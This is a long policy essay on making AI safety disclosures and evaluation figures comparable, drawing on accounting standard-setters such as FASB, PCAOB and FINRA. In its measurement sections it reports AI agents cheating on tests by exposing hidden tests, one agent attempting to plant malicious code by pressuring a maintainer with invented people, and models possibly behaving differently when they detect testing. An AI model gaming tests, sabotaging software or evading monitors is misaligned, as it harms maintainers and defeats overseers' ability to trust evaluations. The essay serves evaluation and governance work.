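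The proposal's larger weakness comes from its choice of reader. Strauss and colleagues deliberately prefer effects on the business to what they call abstract capabilities. But a developer that discovers before release that its model can help make a nerve agent may have suffered no effect on its business. They list harmful outputs and successful attempts to bypass safeguards as signs that a company should review whether to file. The Social Science Research Council's *Quality over Quantity* (2025), the first version of the proposal, adds that companies already track such figures. However, the proposal would not require a filing for a bad figure alone.

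The SEC's periodic reports also do not cover private companies. In 2012 Congress raised the shareholder threshold for reporting from 500 to 2,000 in most cases, and Strauss and colleagues want to reverse this. Anthropic's share offering would require one large developer to file these reports, but not rivals that stay private.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposes disclosures meant for the regulator. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* calls for confidential reports on how far developers have automated their own AI research. The requirement would apply to developers that spend at least $100 million a year on training and have begun to train a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, a scale that only the largest training runs reach today. They would file every quarter, and within four business days of a material change. ARI worries that automated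 research could advance faster than any regulator's cycle for updating its standards. Companies hold the evidence on whether this is happening, and they have commercial reasons to keep it private.

ARI wants examiners to be able to audit most of the reported figures, such as the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work. Developers' own estimates, such as how many hours of researchers' work the AI has replaced, would only supplement them. Each filing would also give the share of autonomous output that people check. If AI agents make 10,000 changes to a developer's code in a week and staff examine 500, the rate is 5 per cent. If the agents double their output and staff still examine 500, it falls to 2.5 per cent. Such a fall might alarm a regulator long before it affected the company's cash flow, so ARI has borrowed the SEC's timetable but defined "material" differently.

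STREAM, a checklist for reporting tests of AI models, is written for outside experts. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew it up in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Its first version covers chemical and biological weapons benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. The 28 criteria fall into six groups: what threat the test represents, how testers built and graded it, how they got the model to perform at its best, how well it did, how well people do, and what the developer concludes. One criterion is to state which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, and another is to state whether experts disagreed about the interpretation.

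*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one report met 16 of 23 criteria in full or in part, but no report came near that total for any single test. The best-reported Gemini test met 5 of 19 applicable criteria, and the best-reported Claude test met 11 of 23. No report fully described how testers had drawn out the model's abilities, or specified what evidence would overturn its conclusions. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, although they sent their scores to the companies for correction. The reports are more than a year old, and later ones may be better.

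The missing details can change what a reader concludes. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 per cent on a test of virology skills, which suggested that o3 was no better at virology. But OpenAI had used a version of the test in which the model picks one correct answer. The test's makers later found that o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent on the harder version, in which the model must identify every correct answer.

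STREAM grades the reporting of a test, not the test itself, so a full report can still describe a poor test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a related project, warns that developers may present a high score for completeness as proof of rigour. It also does not assess whether any result is safe enough, because the criteria differ between jurisdictions and uses. This kind of disclosure standard comes closest to the separation that the mandate requires, though it serves readers who can already interpret a virology score.

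### What to publish and what to keep confidential

Much of what expert readers want to know would also interest rivals and attackers. A regulator can receive such details in confidence, but outsiders then cannot check whether it has understood or acted on them. Publicity can also change behaviour. Saeri and colleagues cite research finding that British listed companies cut their emissions by about 8 per cent relative to European peers after they had to publish them. ARI's compromise is to publish summaries of the filings on safety and oversight, along with combined figures for the industry. These might show that automation is speeding up, but not which developer has stopped checking its agents' work.

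A better rule is to publish each item unless there is a specific reason not to, and then to withhold only the part that the reason covers. The set below applies this rule to five kinds of information, and none of the four designs includes the whole set.

| Disclosure | Main readers | Public | Confidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results | Regulators, researchers, customers | Scores and error ranges, model version, safeguards in use, human scores, a sample question | Full question sets, hazardous answers, sensitive testing methods |
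| Safeguards tested | Regulators, customers, insurers | Types of safeguard, who attacked them and for how long, results, repairs | Working attacks and detection rules |
| Incidents | People affected, regulators, customers, researchers | Events, dates, harm, remedies, near misses | Unrepaired weaknesses, raw logs, personal data |
| Safety-framework changes | Regulators, auditors, the public | Every material change, with old and new wording | Normally nothing |
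| Limits on evaluators' access | Anyone relying on the evaluation | Time, staff, refused requests, effect of redactions | The redacted material |

Publishing evaluation results raises two security concerns. A detailed answer about a pathogen could help an attacker, and published test questions may end up in the training data of later models, which would then score well from memory. McCaslin and colleagues would let the developer withhold the dangerous details from the public, share them with an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement about what it saw. Readers can learn a good deal about a test's difficulty from a single sample question, redacted if necessary, that reveals little sensitive information.

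Disclosures about models that a developer uses only internally also raise a commercial objection. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) suggest in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that developers report benchmark scores with each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. They accept that some details could alert competitors to a new model well before its release, or reveal how much computing power has moved to internal research, which might push competitors to hurry. Regulators could receive this information first, the public could see it after a short delay, and the most sensitive figures could stay confidential.

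Safeguards are harder to describe in public because an attacker can use the description. A misaligned model might also learn from published details how to evade its monitors, as Charnock and colleagues note in their paper on internal deployments. But outsiders improve safeguards by attacking them. Charnock and colleagues describe how a staff member of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. A developer could publish the number and seriousness of such weaknesses immediately, and the details after fixing them. Customers would then know that somebody had tested the safeguards, which they couldn't learn from a list of safeguards alone.

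Security staff object to incident reports, and so do lawyers, because an admission may invite a lawsuit. Developers should disclose some facts without first judging whether they are material. If an AI agent has entered a company's systems, that company needs to know immediately so that it can protect itself, even if the cost to the developer is trivial. The public needs a plain account soon afterwards, and researchers also need reports of near misses. ARI would protect developers from being penalised solely for a truthful disclosure, at least in its filings on automated research. Extending that protection to near misses would remove one reason for staff to stop looking for them.

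Changes to a safety framework raise the fewest difficulties because the framework is already public, but developers still report them badly. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) gathered the published frameworks of twelve developers and compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions, commitment by commitment. For eight of the pairs, the developer had published its own account of the changes. Those accounts omitted 30 per cent of 392 material changes and described another 34 per cent only in general terms, such as by saying that some class of commitment had changed.

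Across the 12 pairs, three-quarters of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them elsewhere. Where an account of the changes existed, it did not identify 70 per cent of these changes, compared with 52 per cent of those that strengthened a commitment. In one case, Google DeepMind dropped the example of a doubling in speed from its threshold for AI that accelerates research, but described the capability levels as "sharpened" in its announcement.

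Zhu's percentages depend on where one commitment ends and the next begins, and the 64 per cent falls to 49 if the documents are compared section by section. Language models did much of the coding, and no other person checked it independently. But anyone can compare the quoted passages, and they are enough to support Zhu's main proposal, that a developer should list every material change and its direction. California already requires a justification for changes, and the EU's code of practice requires a changelog, but a company can satisfy both with a general description. Developers should also keep old versions online. Anthropic has withdrawn three earlier versions of a compliance document, so readers cannot check its list of changes against them.

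The limits on an evaluator's access determine how much confidence the other four items deserve. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the Hugging Face break-in. According to Charnock and colleagues' paper on embedded assessments, they could not question the model involved or inspect the relevant infrastructure data directly, and they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Readers who know about these limits can better judge how much weight to give a statement such as "we found no evidence."

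Developers object that evaluators working inside a company will come across trade secrets, sometimes by accident. The paper proposes giving the developer a narrow right to redact sensitive information before publication, but not findings that are merely embarrassing. The evaluator would keep control of the text and say whether a redaction affects the conclusions. A report could still list the systems that the evaluator asked to see but was not shown, since disclosing a refusal rarely reveals a trade secret.

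### Who chooses the reader

A common core of facts makes sense because one test result can serve a regulator, an insurer and a researcher, but it doesn't remove the need to choose between readers. Someone must still decide what goes into the core, how long it may be, and whose interest prevails when a detail would help researchers but harm a developer. Partnership on AI warns that long reports obscure the material facts, and length would probably also make it harder for a resident to find the one incident that affected her town.

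Choosing who the disclosures are for is partly a policy decision under the two-governments test. Two governments could agree on how to measure how much a model helps with cyberattacks and still disagree about whether the public should see the result, or only investors and regulators. The ISSB and European standards already differ in this way, for reasons unrelated to technique. In Europe, political authorities have made the final decisions. EFRAG, which advises the European Commission on reporting standards, drafted the revised ESRS, but BDO's *EC adopts delegated acts on revised ESRSs and on voluntary standard* reports that the Commission then proposed changes to EFRAG's advice on materiality. One of the changes clarified that companies need not meet the specific needs of each individual user.

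The technical work begins once the reader has a name and a decision to make. If the law names insurers, a board can give underwriters two versions of a report and see whether the extra details change the price they would charge. If it names people living near a data centre, the board can ask them what they would do with a warning, and how soon they would need it. The model mandate therefore needs a further paragraph:

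> 6. The Authority shall name the intended readers of each disclosure and the decisions they face. The Board shall determine what information those decisions require.

Decisions about confidentiality are split between the Board and the Authority in the same way. The Board can work out how much a redaction would limit what readers can learn. Without the model version, for example, nobody can tell whether a score applies to the product on sale. The Board can also ask for evidence that publication would help an attacker or a competitor. The Authority should decide whether the public's interest in a fact outweighs a company's interest in secrecy, preferably by setting a general rule before any particular developer has information it wants to withhold.

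## Turning a safety property into a comparable figure

After a government names a property and the people who need to know about it, a standard-setter has to turn a phrase such as "ability to carry out a cyberattack" into a figure that two laboratories would both arrive at. This takes six steps, and their order matters because each choice limits the next.

1. Name the property narrowly enough that a test could fail to find it.
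2. Choose the unit to count, such as tasks solved, test runs, harmful actions or hours of human work.
3. Fix the test conditions: the model version, its tools, whether its safeguards are on or off, and how much time and money the testers may spend.
4. Set the scoring rules, including rules for results that nobody expected.
5. State the uncertainty.
6. Set a date for revising or withdrawing the measure.

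Two evaluations from the summer of 2026 are useful examples because even experienced testers could not produce a single figure that readers could safely compare.

### One model, three time horizons

METR's best-known measure is the 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR estimated this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by giving it more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the hours measure how long a person would need, not how long the model runs. A model with an 11-hour horizon might spend 40 minutes on an 11-hour task.

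METR (2026) could not settle on a horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes submitted unfinished work containing code that revealed the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer.

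METR normally scores cheating as failure, which gives a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If cheating counts as success, the estimate exceeds 270 hours, far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. If METR discards the cheating attempts, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end is more than five years of full-time work, at about 2,000 hours a year. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement.

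The choice also affects the model's ranking. At 11.3 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer, but at 270 hours it would be far ahead of both.

Each of the three scoring rules suits a different property. An employer who wants a programmer that follows instructions should count cheating as failure, because work that breaks the rules is useless to them. Someone who wants to know whether the model could have solved the task honestly learns nothing from an attempt in which it cheated, and should treat that attempt as missing. A security agency may want to count a successful break-in as a success, but that measures skill at hacking the test, which the 270-hour figure combines with programming skill. The dispute about scoring is therefore partly about what to measure, which the testers should have settled at the first step.

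A standard could set one rule for the main figure and require the other two results beside it. It should also require the cheating rate and the instructions the model received, since METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

The uncertainty has grown as models have approached the limits of the tasks. METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, so the top was less than five times the bottom. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the top of the range was 8 times the bottom under METR's usual rule and nearly 900 times the bottom when METR discarded the attempts in which the model cheated. Discarding them left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

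METR nevertheless concluded that the model's abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art. It relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but it does not follow from the horizon alone, so a report should list supporting evidence separately from the measurement.

### Counting unsanctioned actions

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) set seven models a hacking challenge on simulated networks. It gave them internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to test their full capabilities. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions that went beyond the test, in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into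 approving it, but the maintainer refused.

AISI's totals give two rates, depending on the unit. The share of runs with at least one unsanctioned action is 10 ÷ 122, or 8.2 per cent. The average number of unsanctioned actions per run is 19 ÷ 122, or 0.16.

The uncertainty of the share can be estimated with the Wilson interval, a formula that works better than simpler ones when the count is small. With a share *p*, a number of runs *n* and *z* = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, the limits are:

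(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 10 runs out of 122, this gives 9.5 per cent plus or minus 5.0 percentage points, or about 4.5 to 14.4 per cent. The formula does not apply to actions per run, because one run can contain many actions. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, so the average of 0.16 actions per run is a poor guide to a typical run.

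Neither rate can be used to compare Mythos 5 with GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI attributes 17 of the actions to Mythos 5 and 2 to GPT-5.6 Sol, but these counts depend partly on how many times it ran each model. If it had run Mythos 5 85 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 10 times, both would have averaged 0.2 actions per run. The overall share of 8.2 per cent also depends on which models the testers include. Another 44 runs of models that took no such actions would have lowered it to 6.0 per cent without any model behaving better.

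AISI published the number of runs for each of the two models. It traced both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions to a single run, which leaves nine for Mythos 5.

| | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Five other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 43 | 35 | 44 |
| Runs with an unsanctioned action | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Share of runs | 20.9% | 2.9% | 0% |
| 95% Wilson interval | 11.4–35.2% | 0.5–14.5% | 0–8.0% |
| Unsanctioned actions | 17 | 2 | 0 |
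| Actions per run | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0 |

If Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally prone to such actions, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in fifty. However, that calculation and the intervals assume that the runs were independent. They were not, because one agent left accounts and instructions on the software site GitHub, and later agents found and used them. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. A fair comparison would require knowing how many of those runs each model had. Mythos 5 probably did behave worse in this test, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table.

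A count also gives every action the same weight, whether an agent invented a false identity or left a public message offering to collaborate. In its June progress report, METR (2026) instead rates incidents on two scales, one for how far the agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended and one for how deceptive it was. These ratings depend more on judgement than a count does, so a standard would have to require two people to rate each incident separately and report how often they agreed.

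### The same model under two set-ups

Test conditions can affect a score more than the model's own settings do. ARC-AGI-3 tests how well AI systems learn unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. It does not measure safety, but it is a clear example because one organisation tested the same model on the same games with two harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the game to the model and passes its moves back. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's best score as 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with the other.

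ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI-designed features that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense a long history instead of cutting it off. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even at the lowest reasoning setting, well above its best result in the Standard harness. The 99.9 per cent run also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

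OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, led with the higher figure, 99.9 per cent. News reports then compared it with the 7.8 per cent that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored in the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its launch coverage made this mistake. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7 per cent with 7.8 per cent, which is still a very large gain.

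OpenAI reasonably argues for testing models with the features its customers use. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that preserving reasoning and condensing history raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. Without those features, the model had to work out the game afresh at every move. ARC Prize replies that a shared, minimal interface allows a fair comparison between companies. Both are right because they want to know different things, and ARC Prize now reports both results with labels.

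A safety standard should require each report to give the model's result under a neutral set-up common to all developers, the best result the testers could obtain, and the resources they spent on each. The neutral set-up can make a dangerous model look weak, and an attacker has no reason to use it. But if each developer chooses its own best set-up, a low score may only mean that the developer did not try very hard.

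Even a percentage score needs an explanation. People can solve every ARC-AGI-3 game, yet OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score only 48 per cent on the public set. This is because the score compares the number of actions a player used with a human baseline, so a solution that takes many actions loses marks.

### Counting computing power

Totals for inputs such as computing power depend on which work a developer counts, even though inputs seem easier to measure than abilities. This matters for laws that apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) describes the ambiguities, including distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less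 than $6 million for its V3 model. Casper and colleagues object that this figure left out the cost of the teacher, R1.

Developers often train several versions of a model and keep the best one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, recommends leaving the discarded versions out of the count. Casper and colleagues would include them, because choosing among them was part of making the product.

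Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train the final model, 3 × 10²⁵ to train its teacher and 2 × 10²⁵ on versions it abandons. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶. A law with a threshold of 10²⁶ would cover the model if the developer counted all three, but not if it counted only the final run.

Casper and colleagues would exempt open models and data that a developer gets from others for free, because what it took to produce them may be unknown. A company could exploit this by publishing a half-finished model and then treating it as a free resource. They suggest closing this loophole by counting anything the same developer released shortly beforehand, for example within six months.

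Casper and colleagues would also exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that a threshold does not discourage it. The exemption may be wise policy, but it does not justify recording less computing power than the developer used. Under the model mandate, the Board may not choose a method because of its effect on a developer or a policy. The Board could require developers to report the computing power used for safety work on a separate line, and the government could then decide whether to subtract it. This would be a small change, because Casper and colleagues already want itemised reports that auditors can check, with a justification for every estimate and exemption.

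### Grading doubtful measurements

Casper and colleagues compare estimates of computing power to "fair value" in accounting, which is the price a company would receive for an asset in an orderly sale. The accounting boards require fair values both for assets with a price anyone can look up and for assets that rarely change hands, but they make companies disclose how firm the evidence is. FASB's American rule, issued in 2006, and the IFRS Foundation's international rule, IFRS 13, both sort this evidence into three levels.

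| Level | Evidence for a fair value | Possible counterpart for AI tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An unadjusted market price for an identical asset | Two independent laboratories follow the same written protocol and their results agree within the stated error |
| 2 | Other observable evidence, such as interest rates or the prices of similar assets | One independent laboratory follows a written protocol that others could repeat |
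| 3 | Evidence that outsiders cannot observe, such as the company's own forecasts | The result depends heavily on expert judgement or on data that only the developer holds |

Under IFRS 13, the weakest important input determines the level of the whole measurement. If a company starts from a market price but adjusts it heavily using its own assumptions, the result is Level 3. The company must then disclose more, including the figures it assumed, how it reached the valuation, and how different assumptions would change the result. The convertible notes that caused most of Anthropic's reported loss would probably be at Level 3, since a private company's shares have no market price.

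The weakest-input rule would prevent a precise AI score from hiding a doubtful step. METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol would get the lowest grade, even if software graded most of the tasks perfectly, because the figure depends so heavily on how cheating is treated. METR would then have to publish the alternative figures, which it did voluntarily. ARC Prize's result in the Standard harness would get the second level until another laboratory repeated it.

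The comparison with accounting has a weakness. All three levels of fair value estimate the same quantity, and a company learns how accurate its estimate was when it sells the asset. AI tests have no equivalent of a sale. Two laboratories could agree on a model's score in a hacking exercise even if the exercise is a poor guide to real attacks, so a grade for how reliably they measured the score can't show whether they measured the right thing. Even in accounting, the levels did not prevent a dispute over fair value in 2008 and 2009, when FASB had to issue guidance for markets in which trading had dried up.

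Readers also need to know how far the testers relied on the developer. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels to describe this. The first matches the best current practice. At the second, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on the company's word. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues do not think the top two levels are feasible yet.

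An AI safety report could use both these levels, which grade an audit, and the fair value levels, which grade a figure. Plain descriptions would be better than numbers alone, because a hurried reader may take "Level 1" to mean that a model is safe, when it could equally mean that two laboratories agree that the model is dangerous. Developers should still report findings with the lowest grade, because the most worrying abilities are often the hardest to measure. A developer that could omit weak evidence would report mostly on harmless properties.

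### Gaming, secrecy and withdrawal

A reliable measure may not stay reliable once developers have a reason to score well on it. Without lying, a developer can train a model on questions like those in the test, try several set-ups and publish the best result, or repeat the test until the model scores well by chance. Fixing the test conditions and the number of attempts in advance removes some of these opportunities, and requiring developers to report every attempt removes more.

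The models also take shortcuts. The Next Web's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* reports that AISI found cheating in every frontier model it tested for it. Test designers can prevent this only if they find the loopholes before the models do.

A model that recognises a test and behaves differently because of it is harder to deal with. If it behaves well only when it recognises a test, it would get the same score as a model that always behaves well. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment. AISI could not be sure when its agents understood they were acting on the real internet, or how far they believed they were in a fictional scenario.

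For this reason, METR took some comfort from the visible misbehaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would catch worse. It would worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. A fall in the rate of unsanctioned actions from 8 per cent to 1 could therefore be good or bad news. A standard cannot remove the ambiguity, but it could require three further facts:

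- how often the model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test;
- whether the developer had trained the model against that reasoning, which can teach it to hide its intentions;
- how often monitors found similar behaviour in ordinary use.

Keeping test questions secret prevents models from learning them, but it also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in them. Models had learned questions from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI released in 2024, and the set also contained mistakes. Developers widely used it to report progress until February 2026, when OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended abandoning it.

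OpenAI had examined 138 problems that one of its models did not consistently solve, with at least six experienced engineers reviewing each. They found serious flaws in 82 of them, or 59.4 per cent. Some tests rejected correct answers because, for example, they required a function name that the instructions never mentioned. Others checked for features that nobody had asked for. That rate cannot be applied to the whole set of 500, because OpenAI chose the problems that looked most suspicious. But the 82 flawed problems alone make up 16 per cent of the set, so a model without inside knowledge could hardly score above 84 per cent. The best published score had already reached 80.9 per cent.

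Some models already knew details of the test's problems or solutions, so at high scores the test was partly measuring memory. The problems came from public software projects, which AI developers commonly use as training data. OpenAI questioned models from three companies, including its own, and all of them could reproduce the official solution or exact details of the instructions for some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's identification code.

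OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Within eight months, the leading score on its 731 public problems rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent, and OpenAI has since audited that test as well. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing evidence against its own measure, but it was also one of the companies being compared, and it decided alone when to stop reporting the score. A developer might find flaws in a test sooner when its rivals are ahead.

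An independent body could write the grounds for withdrawing a test into the standard from the start. These might include evidence that models have seen the answers, a certain share of faulty questions, or scores too close to the maximum to separate one model from another. The body could keep the current questions secret, have independent experts check them before use, and publish each set after retiring it, as some examination boards do. This would be expensive because the body would continually need new questions.

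When a measure changes, readers also need to know whether the model or the measure caused the new result. Under IFRS 13, a company may change its valuation technique if the new one represents fair value at least as well, but it must disclose the change and the reason. AI developers could report the old and new measures together for one or two releases before dropping the old one. Old results may also need to expire. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state their assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds, for instance after the developer alters the model.

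### Is it too early for standards?

All these difficulties support the objection that the science is too immature to standardise. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* says, "There is no settled science of frontier assessment." Models quickly reach the top scores, testers often fail to report their uncertainty, and a certificate issued today may not apply to next month's version. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the science cannot yet show whether unauthorised behaviour like that in AISI's test is inevitable.

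A premature standard could do harm. If a law had required SWE-bench Verified scores in 2025, developers would have had a strong reason to keep raising a score that was becoming less meaningful, and regulators might have waited years for permission to replace it. An official figure also carries more authority than the same figure in a company's blog post, even when that authority is undeserved.

This is an argument against fixing a measure too early, but a body can issue reporting rules before it has an agreed measure. Even without a mature science of deception, a report can include how many times each model took a test, which safeguards were off, and how the testers scored cheating. With those facts, a reader can see that 99.9 and 7.8 per cent came from different set-ups. The Council on Foreign Relations article likewise treats the open questions as design requirements for a new body, not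 as "reasons to delay".

Some basic practices are also settled enough that testers could be asked about them now. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure in several recent incidents was a lack of monitoring. AISI had no system for watching its evaluation as it ran, and learned of the problem only when general security software detected unusual internet traffic. A rule could require testers to state who was watching a run and whether those people could stop it. In a statement to the same magazine, Anthropic called for shared standards for building and securing test environments.

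Reporting rules have a limit of their own. They can tell readers that two figures differ in method, but not what either figure would have been under the other method. The GASB stopped at this stage with its guidelines on public services. An AI body could get stuck there too, especially if developers prefer it. The mandate should therefore allow reporting rules to come first, but oblige the Board to return to the question:

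Each measurement standard must specify the property, the unit, the test conditions, the scoring rules and how to state uncertainty. It must lapse on a stated date unless the Board renews it. Where no sound measure of a named property exists, the Board may require developers to report how they tested for it and what they found. Within two years, the Board must either propose a measure or publish its reasons for not doing so.

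## Setting up the body: functions, members, money and oversight

Setting up a board with this mandate means finding members, staff and income, and deciding whether it will do anything besides write standards. Three bodies in US finance combine these functions differently: the FASB, the PCAOB and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, meaning a body that an industry pays for and that writes and enforces rules for that industry's firms, usually under a government agency. FINRA's members are brokers. Most of the AI bodies that companies proposed in 2026 copy FINRA, although it separates measurement from policy less than the other two do.

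### Which jobs to combine

The FASB only writes standards, so it never has to judge a case, and no company can bargain with it over a penalty. The drawback is that the board doesn't see firsthand how its rules work, so it relies on auditors, investors and the SEC to report when companies find ways around them.

The PCAOB's inspectors see audit failures firsthand and can tell the staff who write its standards which ones auditors keep misreading. But when many audits fail in the same way, either the auditors were careless or the standard was unclear, and the PCAOB has a reason to blame the auditors because it wrote the standard. Still, its rules cover how to check a company's accounts and don't limit how much the company may borrow.

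FINRA writes rules on how brokers run their business and treat customers, examines the brokers, and can fine or expel them. Some of its rules set how much risk is acceptable. For example, when a customer buys shares with borrowed money, FINRA generally requires the customer's own stake to be at least 25 per cent of the shares' value. A customer with shares worth $10,000 and a debt of $8,000 has a stake of 20 per cent, so the broker must ask for more money or sell some shares. Calculating the stake is measurement, but setting the 25 per cent minimum is a policy decision, which FINRA makes with the SEC's approval.

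| | FASB | PCAOB | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes | Accounting standards | Audit standards | Rules for brokers |
| Inspects | Nobody | Audit firms | Brokers |
| Disciplines | Nobody | Audit firms and their staff | Brokers and their staff |
| Main income | Compulsory fee on listed companies | Compulsory fees on listed companies and brokers | Fees from its members |
| Sets limits on acceptable risk | No | Not for the companies under audit | Yes |

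An AI body with FINRA's powers could set the pass marks that the model mandate reserves for the Authority. This is not a criticism of FINRA, which was never meant to stay out of policy.

It is less clear whether the Board should also test models. The Council on Foreign Relations article proposes separating the standards, the shared testing equipment and the evaluations, and funding each differently. AI companies would pay for the equipment, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium. Research institutes and civil-rights groups would run the evaluations.

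This would stop a standard-setter from defending a poor test because its own staff run it. However, three organisations would compete for the same few experts, and people who never run tests tend to write unworkable protocols. A reasonable compromise would let the Board try out its methods on real models but leave the official results to others.

### Who sits on the board

The accountants' professional institute ran the FASB's two predecessors, whose members were unpaid, worked part-time and kept their other jobs. The Committee on Accounting Procedure, which issued its first bulletin in 1939, dealt with problems one at a time and often allowed several methods. The Accounting Principles Board took over in 1959, but many of its members were partners in audit firms, whose clients would have to follow its decisions. When the board ruled in 1962 on how to account for a new tax credit, several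 of the largest firms refused to comply. The SEC then let companies choose their method, and the board backed down.

In 1971 the institute asked a group led by Francis Wheat, a former SEC commissioner, to find a better arrangement. The group proposed a small board of full-time, paid members outside the institute. That board, the FASB, began work in 1973. Its seven members must cut their ties with their previous employers. The trustees of a separate foundation appoint the members and manage the board's finances, but are not allowed to tell them what to put in a standard.

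Members keep the habits of their careers even after they cut ties. In *Towards an understanding of the role of standard setters in standard setting* (2013), Abigail Allen and Karthik Ramanna compared the backgrounds of FASB members and SEC commissioners with the standards the FASB proposed. They found that members from financial services were more likely to propose standards that made figures more relevant but less reliable, partly because they favoured fair-value accounting.

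The finding is a correlation, and fair value also had supporters outside the financial industry, so it does not show that anyone deliberately favoured a former employer. Someone who has worked with market prices for 20 years may honestly believe that they are the best evidence of value. Rules against conflicts of interest cannot screen out honest beliefs, which makes the problem harder to solve.

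An AI board recruited mainly from developers' testing teams would probably have a similar bias. Its members would be used to tests of hacking and biology, and might see less need to measure how a chatbot affects lonely people over a year. The Board could balance them with statisticians, accident investigators from aviation or medicine, and people who have bought and used AI systems in hospitals. This mix of backgrounds would make members less likely to all make the same mistake, and none of the added members would need to represent an interest group.

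The staff also need rules. In 2018 US prosecutors charged former PCAOB employees and partners of the audit firm KPMG over leaks of the board's confidential inspection plans. KPMG had hired people from the PCAOB, and it learned from the leaks which of its audits the board would inspect. Advance notice of a secret AI test would be at least as valuable to a developer, which could train its model to pass the test.

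Developers can also pay far more than a non-profit. The Council on Foreign Relations article recommends stable careers and conflict rules, so that evaluation does not become "a waystation to frontier company employment". Shares may be a bigger problem than salaries, since a researcher who leaves a developer may own shares worth many years' pay. Board members should have to sell such shares before they vote on anything, even though some good candidates will refuse to join on those terms.

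### Who pays

For almost 30 years, the FASB depended on sales of its publications and voluntary contributions, many of them from the companies and audit firms that used its standards. The danger of relying on contributions became clear in 2002, when investigators published an email about Enron. The foundation behind the IASB had asked Enron for $500,000 over five years, and an Enron executive wanted to know, before deciding, whether the money would bring any access to the rule-makers. Nobody has shown that it did, but companies will keep asking this if a board has to ask them for money.

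The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 replaced contributions to the FASB with a compulsory annual fee on listed companies, based on their market value. No company can withhold its share because it dislikes a standard. The IFRS Foundation has no power to tax and still relies on contributions from national authorities and audit firms, along with income from publications and licences.

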